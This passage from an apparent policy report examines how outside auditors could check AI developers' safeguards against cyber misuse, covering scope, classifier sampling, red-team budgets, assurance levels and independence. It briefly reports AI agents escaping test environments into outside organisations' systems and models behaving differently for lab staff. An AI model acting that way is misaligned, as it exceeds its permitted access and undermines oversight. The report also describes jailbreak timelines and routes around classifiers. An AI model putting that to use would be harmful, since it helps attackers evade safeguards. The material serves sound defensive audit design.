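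The processing integrity category shows how poorly the criteria fit AI misuse. It requires a system to process data accurately, completely, on time and with proper authorisation. A model that writes a flawless exploit for a paying customer arguably meets that requirement. The audit would cover the harm to the customer's victim only if the developer added a commitment that its system refuses such work and the accountant tested that commitment.

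In 2023 IAPS noted that NIST's catalogue listed about 1,000 controls for ordinary cybersecurity, in 20 families, and that AI developers had no equivalent. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, has its own catalogue of AI controls. Its *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) fills part of that gap by telling auditors what to check for each control. The controls include independent assessments at least once a year and further audits after significant changes.

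Several of the checks would be useful in an audit of misuse controls. The auditor confirms that the developer filters inputs and outputs, regularly runs red-team exercises and uses the findings to improve the filters. Security tests should include attempts at misuse. After repairing a weakness, the developer should test the model again, under attack where relevant. Under the guidelines, the auditor also obtains a full list of the models that the developer built or changed during the period and compares it with the logs of training jobs, which is the same precaution as getting the list of departed workers from payroll.

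Even so, the guidelines mostly cover attacks on the AI system itself. IAPS distinguishes attacks on a model, such as stealing it or corrupting its training data, from attacks that use a model against somebody else. Most of the threats named in the Cloud Security Alliance's checks on inputs and outputs, such as prompt injection and insecure handling of outputs, endanger the model or the software built around it. The filters only have to work "according to organisational policies and applicable laws and regulations", so much depends on the developer's own policies. The guidelines also do not specify how skilled the red team must be, how long it must try or what success rate is too high. An auditor could record that red-teaming took place whether the developer gave a state-level team two months or gave two junior testers an afternoon.

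### Breaches at companies that had passed

Intruders stole data on about 40 million payment cards from the American retailer Target in late 2013. Its chief executive said Target had been certified as meeting the card industry's standard that September, about two months before the theft.

The intruders who breached Target's network got in with a password stolen from a refrigeration contractor and then reached the tills. Target's recently installed malware detection software raised alarms before most of the data left the network, but nobody acted on them in time. Staff for a US Senate committee later reconstructed the attack using Hutchins and colleagues' kill chain, which divides an intrusion into stages, and found several stages at which Target had missed a chance to stop it.

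The detection software was installed and running, as an auditor could have confirmed. The weakness was in how staff responded to its alarms, which is harder to test by examining records. A company that has never had a serious intruder has no record of how its staff would treat an alarm about one. Testers who broke in without warning, as they do under CBEST, would have had a better chance of finding the problem.

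Before the Target case, assessors had also passed Heartland Payment Systems, a card processor that disclosed a very large breach in January 2009. Visa removed Heartland from its list of compliant companies after the breach. That year, a senior Visa executive said investigators had not yet found a company that was compliant when it was breached.

That defence of the standard may be accurate, but it makes the standard almost impossible to criticise. Investigators who examine a breached company in detail will nearly always find a missed patch or an unread log, and they would probably find similar lapses at many companies that were never breached. A fair test would examine both groups in equal detail. The defence is also little help to customers, who have to decide whether to trust a company before any breach and have only the assessment to go on.

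### Fast reports and identical reports

A weak audit can also mislead people even if no breach occurs. Dozens of software companies now sell tools that help businesses prepare for SOC 2. These tools can collect evidence directly from a client's systems, so the accountant needs fewer screenshots. But most vendors are not accounting firms and can't sign a report. Some refer clients to networks of accountants, often small firms, and advertise completion within weeks or even hours.

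Accountants interviewed by the Journal of Accountancy fear that this pressures firms to do less work. The marketing for some referrals alludes to thousands of reports a year. If ten examiners produced 1,000 reports annually, each report would get a little more than two days of one person's time. An examiner in that position may have to accept the client's answers without checking them. Terry O'Brien of the audit firm Schellman described reports that are identical except for the client's logo. The accountants interviewed have an interest in the matter because they compete with the cheaper firms. The vendors reply that their tools make SOC 2 more accessible and efficient.

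Accounting firms already undergo peer review, in which other accountants inspect a selection of their work. According to the Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*, the AICPA warned reviewers in May 2026 that one SOC 2 file is often not enough to reveal whether a firm repeats the same work for different clients. If the deadlines look unreasonable, reviewers may compare about five engagements from different partners. A firm that used identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests for different clients, without regard to their particular risks, would not have met professional standards. It might then have to change its quality controls or pay an outsider to review completed work.

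The best-known accusations concern Delve, an American start-up that sold AI tools for obtaining SOC 2 reports and other security credentials. On 18 March 2026 an anonymous author, who claimed to work for a Delve client, alleged that the company had fabricated evidence of tests and board meetings and relied on auditors who approved reports without proper checks. Sherry writes in *The Delve Scandal*, a report for the business magazine Inc., that the author compared what were said to be leaked reports and claimed that all of them used identical words to describe how well a certain security procedure worked.

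Delve disputed the allegations on 20 March, saying that its templates were only starting points, that customers were responsible for finalising their own material, and that similar reports were to be expected when many companies adopt the same standard controls. It also said customers could choose their own auditor or one from its network of independent, accredited firms that other platforms also used. On 3 April its founders called the posts a "coordinated smear campaign" based on fabricated claims and data taken out of context, according to *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) in MIT's student newspaper, The Tech.

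Neither Inc. nor The Tech verified the central claims. Y Combinator, the start-up programme that had backed Delve, removed it from its directory, which one founder described as "parting ways". Wispr Flow, a client, began an internal review and reported gaps between its policies and its practice. Such gaps are common in growing companies and do not show that anyone invented evidence. The AICPA states on its *System and Organization Controls* page that it is looking into anonymous allegations about an unnamed compliance vendor.

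The Delve dispute shows how little a customer can learn from one audit report, whether or not the allegations are true. A customer with a single report cannot see whether its wording is repeated in others, and identical wording might come from a shared template or from an audit that never took place. The alleged pattern became visible when somebody compared hundreds of reports. Clients of an AI auditor would have the same difficulty, but there are only a few leading developers, so an overseer could read and compare every report.

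### Whether audits reduce breaches

Cases such as Target show that an audited company can still suffer a breach, but they don't show whether audits make breaches less common. To find out, researchers would have to compare companies that are alike except for the audit, which they can seldom do. A company that pays for a certificate may also have a larger security budget, which would make audits look more effective than they are. It may also keep better logs, and so discover and report breaches that other companies would miss, which would make audits look less effective than they are.

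The British government reports that organisations with the controls required by Cyber Essentials, its basic security certificate, make 92% fewer insurance claims. The scheme requires simple measures such as prompt updates and secure settings, which should stop many routine attacks. But the figure probably overstates the effect of these measures, because organisations that seek the certificate are likely to be more careful in other ways too.

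*Meaningful Healthcare Security* (Juhee Kwon and Eric Johnson, 2018) made a more careful comparison. It matched American hospitals that had attested to meeting federal standards for electronic health records with similar hospitals that had not, and compared how breaches changed in each group. The standards included a security risk assessment. The attesting hospitals had fewer breaches by outsiders in the short term, but the improvement did not continue the following year. Accidental breaches by staff rose at first and later fell. Kwon and Johnson found no link between attestation and malicious breaches by insiders.

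The hospitals mostly vouched for themselves, and the government audited some of them later, so an independent audit might do more. A hospital can reduce accidents by training its staff and locking its filing cabinets, but an insider who means to steal records can learn the new rules and work around them. Misuse by a determined attacker is closer to insider theft than to an accident.

None of this evidence bears directly on catastrophic attacks. If an audit halved the risk of an event that would otherwise occur once in 50 years, there would most likely be no events in a decade with or without the audit. Researchers would have to use smaller incidents as a guide, but the measures that prevent a stolen laptop from becoming a data breach may do nothing to stop a well-funded attacker.

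### What would carry over to misuse

The Type 2 method suits controls that people carry out repeatedly. If a developer promises to review serious warnings within a day, an accountant can sample six months of warnings and check how quickly each was reviewed. The managers' written statement is also useful because it commits the company to a claim that an outsider can show to be false.

The way auditors treat exceptions works less well for controls on AI misuse. An accountant who finds one late account closure among 60 may report it and still conclude that the control worked. That is reasonable for ordinary lapses, since most former employees never try to log in again. But attackers look for lapses. If a classifier covers 59 of the 60 routes by which customers can reach a model, a persistent attacker may find the uncovered one and send every request through it.

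Letting the company choose what the audit covers is risky for the same reason. Brundage and colleagues warn of "abstraction errors", in which an auditor examines one part and draws a conclusion about the whole. A developer could commission a sound report on its main chat product while attackers used the same model through a cloud reseller with weaker monitoring. PCI DSS avoids part of this problem because it covers every system that handles card data. A misuse audit could similarly cover every system that runs the model, including partners' machines.

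Yearly audits rest on the assumption that systems and attackers change slowly. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors state the conditions under which each finding holds, and that the finding lapse automatically when those conditions change. Auditors would periodically examine matters that change slowly, such as governance, return after a new release or a serious incident, and use automated checks for settings that can change overnight. The Cloud Security Alliance also calls for audits after significant changes. ISO 27001's surveillance visits are an older, slower version of this approach.

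Threat-led testing comes closest to what an audit of misuse controls needs, since it is the only one of the four built around an intelligent opponent. Testers could open ordinary customer accounts at an AI developer and attempt misuse against a practice network, without telling the staff who monitor accounts. It would also be useful to give the testers a working jailbreak at the start, to test whether account monitoring would catch someone who had already got past the model's refusals and classifiers.

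A bank knows more about its own failures than an AI developer does. Testers can show the bank exactly which of its systems they reached, and after a real theft, somebody can trace the fraud committed with the stolen cards. The retailer Target learned of its breach from the US Justice Department, after the stolen cards had been used. When a developer's classifier misses an attacker, the damage happens on someone else's network, and the victim may never learn which model the attacker used. The developer can then show its auditor a year without known incidents, although attackers may have used its model in several attacks.

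SOC 2's restricted reports partly address the problem of secrecy, because a developer could use one to disclose details of its safeguards to a few qualified readers without publishing them for attackers. But an ordinary SOC 2 report goes to customers, and an AI developer's customers include the people its misuse controls are meant to stop. The full report would have to go to a narrower group, such as regulators and insurers, and a hospital that wanted to know whether the safeguards worked would have to rely on a summary.

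## What an audit of cyber misuse controls would have to verify

An auditor can't judge whether a developer's safeguards against cyber misuse are adequate until someone decides which products the audit covers, which attackers the safeguards should stop and how often they may fail. These decisions have to come before the evidence, because a developer that makes them afterwards can choose criteria that its safeguards already meet.

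### From scope to conclusion

Suppose a developer offers one model by six routes: a chat product, a programming tool, an API, two cloud resellers and a customised version for a bank. An audit of the chat product alone would miss the other five. Brundage and colleagues call this abstraction error portfolio blindness. They point out that developers also have preview versions for partners and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product, so the riskiest system may be one that nobody examined. OpenAI groups its controls under research, internal deployment, external deployment and incident response, a reasonable outline for the scope of a misuse audit.

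The audit's scope also has to specify which threat it covers. OpenAI has agreed to let four outside organisations see model checkpoints, source code and monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Their first assignments mostly concern whether models act against their developer's intentions and whether OpenAI would notice if they did. The insurer would learn little from a good result about whether a criminal with an ordinary account can obtain an exploit.

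An auditor can find the controls that matter for a given threat by tracing the path from the attacker to the harm. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) does this for a catastrophic cyberattack by an outside user. The developer can intervene by testing the model's cyber abilities, deciding whether to deploy it, blocking answers, detecting patterns of misuse and responding to incidents. Each of these becomes a unit to audit. The paper is about auditors inside a company who report to its board, but outside auditors could use the same method.

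The auditor then writes a testable control objective for each unit, such as "a customer without trusted access cannot obtain a working exploit from the model, by any route, with less than a stated amount of effort." An objective like "the classifier blocks harmful requests" is too vague to test, and no developer could promise that the classifier will always do so.

Audit criteria state the objective as testable conditions. They might require that every route to the model use the current classifier, that every request be logged, and that the classifier block at least 99% of prohibited test requests. They must also limit the share of security requests that are wrongly blocked, for example to 2%, because otherwise a classifier that blocked everything would pass. The Frontier Model Forum describes suitable test sets, which mix requests the model should refuse with requests it should answer cautiously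 or in full.

Gomez and colleagues list the records an auditor would need at each phase of a model's life, with an example test for each. Unredacted board minutes, for instance, can show whether a release went ahead despite an unresolved safety concern. Full red-team reports let the auditor check whether the developer fixed the cause of a weakness or only blocked the prompts that exposed it. Written policies are weaker evidence. The credit agency Equifax had risk registers and incident policies in 2017, but left known vulnerabilities unpatched until attackers used them. An auditor should therefore rely on direct tests where possible, then on system records, and only then on what managers say.

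The auditor should decide on the tests before seeing any results. Brundage and colleagues recommend registering the questions, measures and criteria for success in advance, as scientists do for some experiments. They also want developers to promise not to train on the auditor's prompts, and suggest planting distinctive text among the prompts so that a breach could be detected later.

An exception is a result that fails a criterion. Gomez and colleagues give a sample finding in which the company's routine deletion schedule had removed conversation records before anyone could investigate an incident. They rate the finding medium and suggest keeping flagged sessions longer, for example for 90 days. The rating might need to be higher in a misuse audit, because missing records can also hide failures of the classifier and of account monitoring.

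The audit ends with a report, which Brundage and colleagues say should state its scope, its assurance level, any reservations and the reasoning behind each conclusion. It should also list what the auditor left out and why. If the company refused access without a good reason, the auditor should count the refusal against it.

### Eight controls and how each could fail

Auditors have no agreed procedure for most of this work. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked leaders from industry, government and civil society to rank the field's tasks by importance, and developing audit protocols came seventh. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells such assessments, and the paper discloses this conflict.

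The table sets out one possible audit. Its last column gives the source of each idea, or "synthesis" for tests and failure conditions that follow from the known weaknesses of each control rather than from a single source.

| Control | What the auditor asks | Evidence that answers it | What counts as failure | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability assessment | Did the tests reveal the model's full cyber ability? | Results without safeguards and on the version closest to release; the auditor's repeat of a sample | The repeat scores much higher, or the developer tested only an early version | Timing of tests: Frontier Model Forum. Repeat: Brundage and colleagues. Failure conditions: synthesis |
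| Refusals and classifiers | Does every route block prohibited requests, even disguised ones? | Settings in use, hidden test requests, logs, attacks by skilled testers | A route without the classifier, or a repeatable way past it within the testers' budget | Adversarial test results: Gomez and colleagues. Routes and budget: synthesis |
| Account monitoring | Would staff notice an attacker who had got past the classifier? | Test accounts that imitate an attack over several days; records of attacks the developer blocked | Nobody notices the accounts, or staff act only after the attack is complete | Review of blocked attacks: Gomez and colleagues. Test accounts: synthesis |
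| User vetting | Are approved users who they claimed to be, and do they still qualify? | Applications checked against outside registers; invented applicants; a list of exempt customers | An invented company gains access, or a former employee keeps it | False credentials and changed jobs as risks: Frontier Model Forum. Tests: synthesis |
| Weight security | Could a thief or an employee copy the model? | Access lists, transfer logs, a hired team's attempt to steal a dummy file | The dummy file leaves the network and nobody notices | Checks on access to weights: Gekker and colleagues. Dummy file: synthesis |
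| Internal use | Could staff or test agents turn a less restricted version on outsiders? | A list of internal versions and their permissions; attempts to get out of the test environment | An unlisted version, or an agent that reaches an outside system | Escape from containment: OpenAI. Tests: synthesis |
| Incident response | Can the staff on duty cut off an attacker and warn victims in time? | An unannounced exercise, timed records of past incidents | Nobody on duty may suspend a service, or the records needed are gone | Authority and exercises: Gekker and colleagues. Lost records: Gomez and colleagues. Unannounced timing: synthesis |
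| Release decisions | Do bad results change what the developer releases? | Minutes, recorded objections, dates of test results and approvals | A release went ahead with an unresolved objection or before the results arrived | Minutes and objections: Gomez and colleagues. Comparison of dates: synthesis |

In a capability assessment, a low score can mean that the model is weak or that the testers failed to get its best performance. Repeating a sample of the developer's tests will expose selective reporting. But an auditor who uses the developer's tools and instructions may repeat the developer's underestimate, so the auditor should choose the tools for part of the sample.

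The row on internal use covers model versions that customers never see. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face were among them, with safeguards reduced so that testers could measure their full cyber abilities. An employee with access to such a version could also misuse it on purpose. An audit limited to customer use would miss both dangers.

Release decisions are hard to interpret when nothing has gone wrong. Gomez and colleagues suggest looking for a documented case in which the safety framework stopped or changed a release. Without such a case, the framework may never have had to intervene, or managers may ignore it. To help tell which, the auditor can look for results that came close to a threshold and check whether anyone delayed a launch to investigate them.

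A sample audit plan by Gomez and colleagues allows 100 days of work for the cyber capability assessment, 100 for the safety classifier and 80 for incident response. If the other five controls took 80 days each, the total would be 680 days, or about three people's work for a year.

### Checking the blocking of cyber requests

For refusals and classifiers, the second row of the table, an auditor has to establish a lot before a test result means anything. The auditor must first confirm that the model and safeguards being tested are the ones customers use.

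An auditor can compare cryptographic fingerprints to check that the model weights in use are the ones that passed the safety evaluation. A fingerprint is a short code that a computer calculates from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. Gomez and colleagues propose a check of this kind. The Cloud Security Alliance also tells auditors to confirm that the developer signs its model files and validates them before deployment.

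The requests a system blocks can change even when the fingerprint of the model's weights still matches, because blocking also depends on the classifier and its cut-off, the model's standing instructions and the rules that determine which model answers which customer. If the developer raises the cut-off after complaints about false alarms, the classifier will block fewer attackers, but the fingerprint will stay the same. Brundage and colleagues call such changes configuration drift. The auditor should record every setting that affects blocking and compare the record with the live system on dates the developer doesn't know in advance.

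An auditor may be unable to inspect the files at a cloud reseller. The auditor could instead send the same prompts to the tested version and the reseller's version and compare the statistical patterns in their answers. This should show whether the reseller is running a different model, but it may miss a small change to the classifier unless some prompts score close to the classifier's cut-off.

Next, the auditor checks that the list of six routes is complete. Billing records show the paid routes, but the auditor also needs records of where the developer has installed the model to find free previews and internal tools. The auditor then has to test each route separately, because if an uncovered route carried one in every 1,000 requests, a random sample of 300 requests would miss it 74% of the time.

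To check the logs, the auditor sends 300 marked requests through all six routes at recorded times. Each request should later appear in the logs with the classifier's score, the action taken and the settings in force. The auditor can also compare the number of requests logged with the number billed. For customers whose contracts forbid the developer from keeping records, the auditor can confirm only that the classifier runs. The auditor should exclude this traffic from any conclusion about monitoring and report its share of the total.

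### What a random sample can show

The auditor now sends prohibited requests, and the classifier blocks every one. How much this proves depends on the number of requests. If the true failure rate is p, the chance that n random tests all succeed is (1 − p)^n. The auditor looks for the highest failure rate that would still produce a clean result one time in 20, which means setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05. The solution is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

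upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The table gives the bound for several sample sizes. The last column shows how an attacker would fare over 100 independent attempts if the failure rate equaled the bound.

| Random tests, no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 11.3% | Over 99.9% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 99% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
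| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10% |

For many ordinary controls, such as closing departed workers' accounts on time, 60 clean results are good evidence. One failure among the 60 raises the upper bound on the failure rate to only about 7.7%, which a company might accept while it fixes the cause.

An attacker keeps trying and needs to succeed only once, so even a safeguard that fails on 1% of attempts gives him a good chance. He can also learn from a refusal and change his next request, which would make his chances better than those in the table. Once a method works, he will reuse it, and his success rate may rise from 1% to nearly 100%. Account monitoring lowers his chances. If the developer suspends an account after ten blocked requests, 100 attempts will require about ten accounts, and opening them may attract attention.

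The bound also applies only to the kind of requests the auditor sampled. Random sessions from ordinary traffic would be nearly useless. If 100 sessions in 10 million were malicious, a sample of 300 would almost certainly contain none. The auditor has to write malicious requests instead, but can't sample them at random because nobody has a list of every possible disguise. If the 300 tests were rewordings of ten basic tricks, they might provide little more evidence than ten tests, for which the bound is 26%.

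### Testers with a stated budget

Attackers search for weaknesses, so the auditor needs people who do the same. Past results suggest how much time they should have. The UK AI Security Institute took about six hours to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. Investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, got past the safeguards of Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT in less than 12 hours each, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026).

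In covert tests in spring 2026, GAO asked two of the four platforms, chosen at random, about an attack on the electricity grid and the other two about an explosive device. All four refused some requests or took other protective action, such as suspending an account. GAO judged the resulting plans largely viable, but its investigators had also used outside sources and their own experience, so the tests do not show how much the models contributed. GAO agreed with Anthropic that there were too few trials for statistical significance or for comparing the platforms.

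A team that gives up after ten hours has shown very little. Suppose six skilled testers spend 100 hours each, with ordinary accounts and a fixed computing budget. They succeed if they find a method that works on at least half of a hidden set of prohibited requests and produces exploits that run on a practice network. If they fail, and if every hour of work had the same chance of success, the auditor can be 95% confident that testers like these would need more than 200 hours on average, a third of the 600 hours they spent in total.

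At $150 an hour, 200 hours of work would cost $30,000. That might deter a petty criminal but not a ransomware group that earns millions, and certainly not a state. The estimate is rough because testers learn as they work, and an attacker may be more skilled or may buy a jailbreak from someone who is. But it gives the insurer a cost to compare with an attacker's potential gain, unlike a statement that "red-teaming found no critical issues."

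Suppose the testers fail on five routes but get through in 40 hours on the sixth, where a reseller still runs last month's classifier. The control has failed, even if the average over all the routes looks good, because its objective covered every route. If the reseller updates the classifier, the auditor tests that route again. The report should still give the dates when the old version was in use, because attackers could have used the route on those days. The auditor might conclude that the control met its criteria on five routes throughout November and on the sixth only from the 19th.

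### Four levels of assurance

Even a careful audit report depends on what the auditor accepted without verifying. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make those assumptions clear. The durations and costs in the table are their estimates, which they call very uncertain. The last two columns apply their general descriptions of the levels to the blocking of cyber requests.

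| Level | Typical duration and cost | What the auditor could establish | What could stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | The tested version blocked the auditor's requests | Gaps between documents and practice; other versions of the model |
| AAL-2, moderate | Several months; $1 million or more | Customers use the tested version, and the developer's own tests give the same results when repeated | Problems outside the sample; long-running concealment |
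| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | The control works on all known routes, under continuous observation | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | The control works even if the developer tries to cheat | Entirely new ways to evade verification |

At AAL-1, the auditor largely accepts the company's statements. Brundage and colleagues admit that this work would not count as an audit under some standards in other fields. At AAL-2, the auditor relies mainly on direct evidence but assumes that the samples are representative and that the company isn't actively deceiving anyone. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

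AAL-3 is not yet feasible because the auditor would have to account for the developer's computing power closely enough to detect any undisclosed major training run or deployment. This requires logs whose origin an outsider can verify mathematically, and automated monitoring of every model. Brundage and colleagues describe such accounting as technically challenging. The developer would also have to let auditors examine any system or decision for years, and someone other than the developer would have to pay them.

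AAL-4 would also require auditors to verify the hardware. They would need cryptographic or other technical proof from the chips of which software was running, and would destroy some chips to look for tampering. Several teams that shared no tools or suppliers would each check the same facts. Some of the technology exists in early form. The non-profit OpenMined has worked with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute on evaluations inside secure hardware that protects both sides' secrets, but only with small systems that were not in commercial use. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if large investments began soon.

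The checks on the six routes would fit AAL-2. Their weakest point is the list of routes, which is based on the developer's own records. A developer would struggle to hide a route that it sells, because the auditor could find it as a customer would, but it could much more easily leave out a version that only employees use.

A higher assurance level mainly protects against a dishonest or careless developer. It does not improve the classifier, and an honest company with AAL-4 could still be vulnerable to a jailbreak nobody thought of. For catastrophic misuse, it may be worth spending more on skilled testers before paying for proof that the company has hidden nothing.

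### When findings expire

A finding about blocked requests applies only to the combination of model, settings and routes that was tested. Under the "live certification" that Brundage and colleagues propose, the certificate could be suspended or downgraded whenever the model or classifier cut-off changes or a route is added, until the auditor has reviewed the change.

Events outside the company can also invalidate an audit finding, even if the developer's system has not changed. If somebody publishes a universal jailbreak, for example, the finding that skilled testers needed more than 200 hours no longer holds. A certificate for this control should therefore lapse when a new jailbreak becomes known, and return only after the developer has fixed the weakness and the auditor has tested the fix.

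Developers adjust their systems constantly, so a certificate that lapsed after every adjustment would hardly ever be valid. Brundage and colleagues note that there is no consensus on how large a change should trigger recertification. One solution is to scale the review to the size of the change. After a small adjustment, an automated system could send 3,000 hidden test requests overnight and compare the results with earlier ones. A new model would need another review by skilled testers. The auditor would have to replace some of the hidden requests regularly, because a developer that saw the same ones every week could tune its classifier to them.

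Major model releases also come quickly, about 110 days apart by an estimate that Gomez and colleagues cite. If one developer kept to that pace, a 90-day audit begun on release day would describe the current model for only 20 days after it finished. Testing before release would help, but would require delaying the launch or shortening the audit. Gomez and colleagues describe rapid reviews that take six to eight weeks but give only limited assurance.

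Some audit findings stay valid longer than others. Gomez and colleagues expect assurance about a model's behaviour to become outdated fastest, because models and jailbreaks change often. Logging and access controls change more slowly, and decision-making procedures more slowly still. A finding that the safety committee can stop a release might stand for a year. Each finding needs its own expiry date, because a single date for the whole report would be too late for findings about the classifier or too early for findings about the committee.

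### No standard for "sufficient"

The criteria for the six routes included a 99% blocking rate and a 600-hour search, but no published standard sets those numbers. Brundage and colleagues write that no universally accepted and sufficiently detailed criteria exist for frontier AI audits. The Frontier Model Forum, which represents the developers, says it is still unclear which combination of evidence shows that a model has reached a cyber threshold. Gekker and colleagues add that the field lacks consensus on what to test and still needs sampling strategies and report templates. Anthropic acknowledges that standards for how embedded evaluators report their findings are also unsettled, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

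Without a public standard, an auditor can check a developer against its own policy. But if the developer has promised only to reduce risk "sufficiently", the auditor has to decide what level is sufficient or accept the developer's answer. Either way, a private organization makes a decision about public safety. It would be better for the auditor to report a measurement, such as how many hours skilled testers spent trying and failing to bypass the controls, and for a public authority to set the pass mark. The authority could then set a higher mark for a model that helps attack power grids than for one that helps write fraudulent emails.

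A pass mark is useful only if different auditors would get similar measurements. Gekker and colleagues call for studies of whether assessors reach consistent results and whether organisations that score well suffer fewer incidents. Catastrophic attacks are too rare for anyone to answer the second question soon. The first is easier to answer, because a developer could let three teams attack the same version of its system with the same budget. If one team got through in six hours and another failed after 600, whether the system met a pass mark of 200 hours would depend mostly on which team the developer had hired.

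## Who audits, with what access, and under which laws

A developer normally chooses and pays the team that tests its safeguards and decides what that team may see, which affects whether an audit changes anything. Suppose it costs a developer $5 million a year to run its newest classifier on every route to its model. If there is a 50% chance that an auditor would find and report a gap in that coverage, a developer that cared only about money would close the gap only if a bad report would cost it more than $10 million. If the auditor is afraid of losing the client and the chance falls to 20%, that threshold rises to $25 million. Many developers have better motives, but people want audits mainly as protection against those that do not.

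### When the audited company pays

Financial auditing has a long record of this conflict of interest. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. Enron collapsed the next year, after investors learned that it had hidden large debts. Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which barred auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the listed companies they audit. The act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect the auditors.

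The Board's inspectors re-examine a selection of finished audits. In 46% of those they reviewed in 2023, and 39% in 2024, the firm had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. At the four largest American firms, the share fell from 26% to 20%. Inspectors pick many audits because they look risky, so the average audit is probably better. A company's accounts can also be correct even if its audit was deficient. Poor work can result from too little time or staff as well as from a wish to please the client, and the figures do not separate these causes. Still, weak audits are common even when auditors know that their work may be checked.

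An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat provides better evidence about how payment affects auditors. Factories there hired their own environmental auditors, who often reported pollution just below the legal limit. In a study published in 2013, Esther Duflo and three other economists randomly chose a group of factories and assigned auditors to them at random. They paid these auditors a fixed fee from a central pool and sent a second team to repeat some of the measurements. The auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

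The economists changed several rules at once, so the result does not show what central payment would achieve alone. A chimney measurement is also easier to repeat than a search for jailbreaks, where two honest teams may get different results. But the experiment is rare evidence that more truthful audits can change what audited companies do, at least where a regulator can punish them.

### Protecting an auditor's independence

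The easiest way to address an auditor's conflicts of interest is to disclose them. An auditor can list every other contract it has with the developer, and an insurer who reads the list can give the report less weight. This helps only readers who have an alternative. If every available auditor has similar contracts, the insurer can do little about the problem.

Cooling-off periods reduce an auditor's incentive to please a client in the hope of a job there. Under American law, a member of an audit team generally has to wait a year before taking a senior financial post at the client, and the partner in charge has to hand over the audit after five years. Inspectors need similar rules. KPMG, one of the four largest audit firms, hired staff from the oversight Board, and some of its people then obtained confidential lists of audits the Board planned to inspect. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in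 2019 for this and for cheating on training exams. An AI auditor who left for a developer could similarly take along the hidden test requests. Cooling-off periods would be more burdensome in AI, though, because so few people have the skills and many of them have already worked for a developer.

Accreditation lets an outside body exclude incompetent or compromised auditors. It works only if the body is willing to withdraw an accreditation, which is hard when there are three auditors and five companies that need an auditor. Inspection is a separate task that checks finished audits. For example, an inspector could repeat some of the test requests from an audit of a classifier and check whether the auditor had tested the route through the cloud reseller. Nobody yet inspects audits of AI developers in this way.

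If each developer paid into a central fund, for example $1 million a year, and a public body chose the auditor, developers would no longer be able to replace a strict auditor with a more agreeable one. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* already requires each large developer to pay a share of the state's cost of administering the law. The fee does not cover the audits, which developers pay for directly, but the legislature could extend it to include them.

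### Testers and investigators

Most outside examinations of AI models still fall short of an audit. A developer typically gives a specialist company or a non-profit a few weeks with a model before release, under a contract that specifies which questions to examine. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that these evaluators often get limited access, information and time. A team that can only send prompts through an ordinary account learns roughly what an attacker could learn in the same period. It cannot tell which safeguard stopped each attempt, so it may not notice if one is switched off.

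The UK AI Security Institute has tested leading models since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Its American counterpart, CAISI, tests models that developers submit voluntarily. Government institutes do not depend on developers' fees, so they can report findings that a developer dislikes, but the developer could then submit its next model late or not at all. The US Government Accountability Office avoided this problem in its covert tests because its investigators used the products without asking the developers.

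A tester can depend on a company even if the company doesn't pay it. Under an unpaid agreement, the non-profit METR examined whether Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 could speed up AI research, Tom's Guide reports. Anthropic could review and edit the public summary, though METR approved the final text. METR disclosed this arrangement, and a review can catch mistakes, but readers of the summary cannot see what changes Anthropic requested.

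METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, also investigated and documented the intrusion at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. METR then began to examine Anthropic's incidents, in which Claude models got out of test environments and into outside organisations' systems. METR proposes to read the agents' transcripts, interview employees and study the training that may have encouraged the behaviour.

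An investigator who starts from a known failure can trace its cause without needing a representative sample. This method is less useful for misuse, because someone first has to notice the attack and connect it to a particular model.

### Embedded evaluators and the choice of Accenture

Embedded evaluators work inside the company for a long time. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), their employee-like access would let them observe a model during training, follow decisions about its release and speak to staff. In an audit of cyber safeguards, this access would help them discover changes sooner. If a manager raised the classifier's cut-off, an embedded evaluator could learn of it the next day, while a yearly auditor might find the change in a log ten months later.

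Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, agrees that auditors need to talk to people. He told Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that a million documents can be as useless to an auditor as none. But he fears that evaluators who share an office and Friday drinks with the staff will find it hard to criticise them. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture." Rotating the evaluators every year or two would weaken these friendships, but it would also replace people who had just learned how the company works.

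Employee-like access can also distort a test. Researchers at the non-profit lab Transluce gave models the same tasks while varying who appeared to be asking, and the models tended to answer people from AI labs more cautiously. The effects were small on average. Evaluators who test refusals only from inside the company might still overestimate how often the model would refuse a stranger, so they should repeat the tests from ordinary customer accounts.

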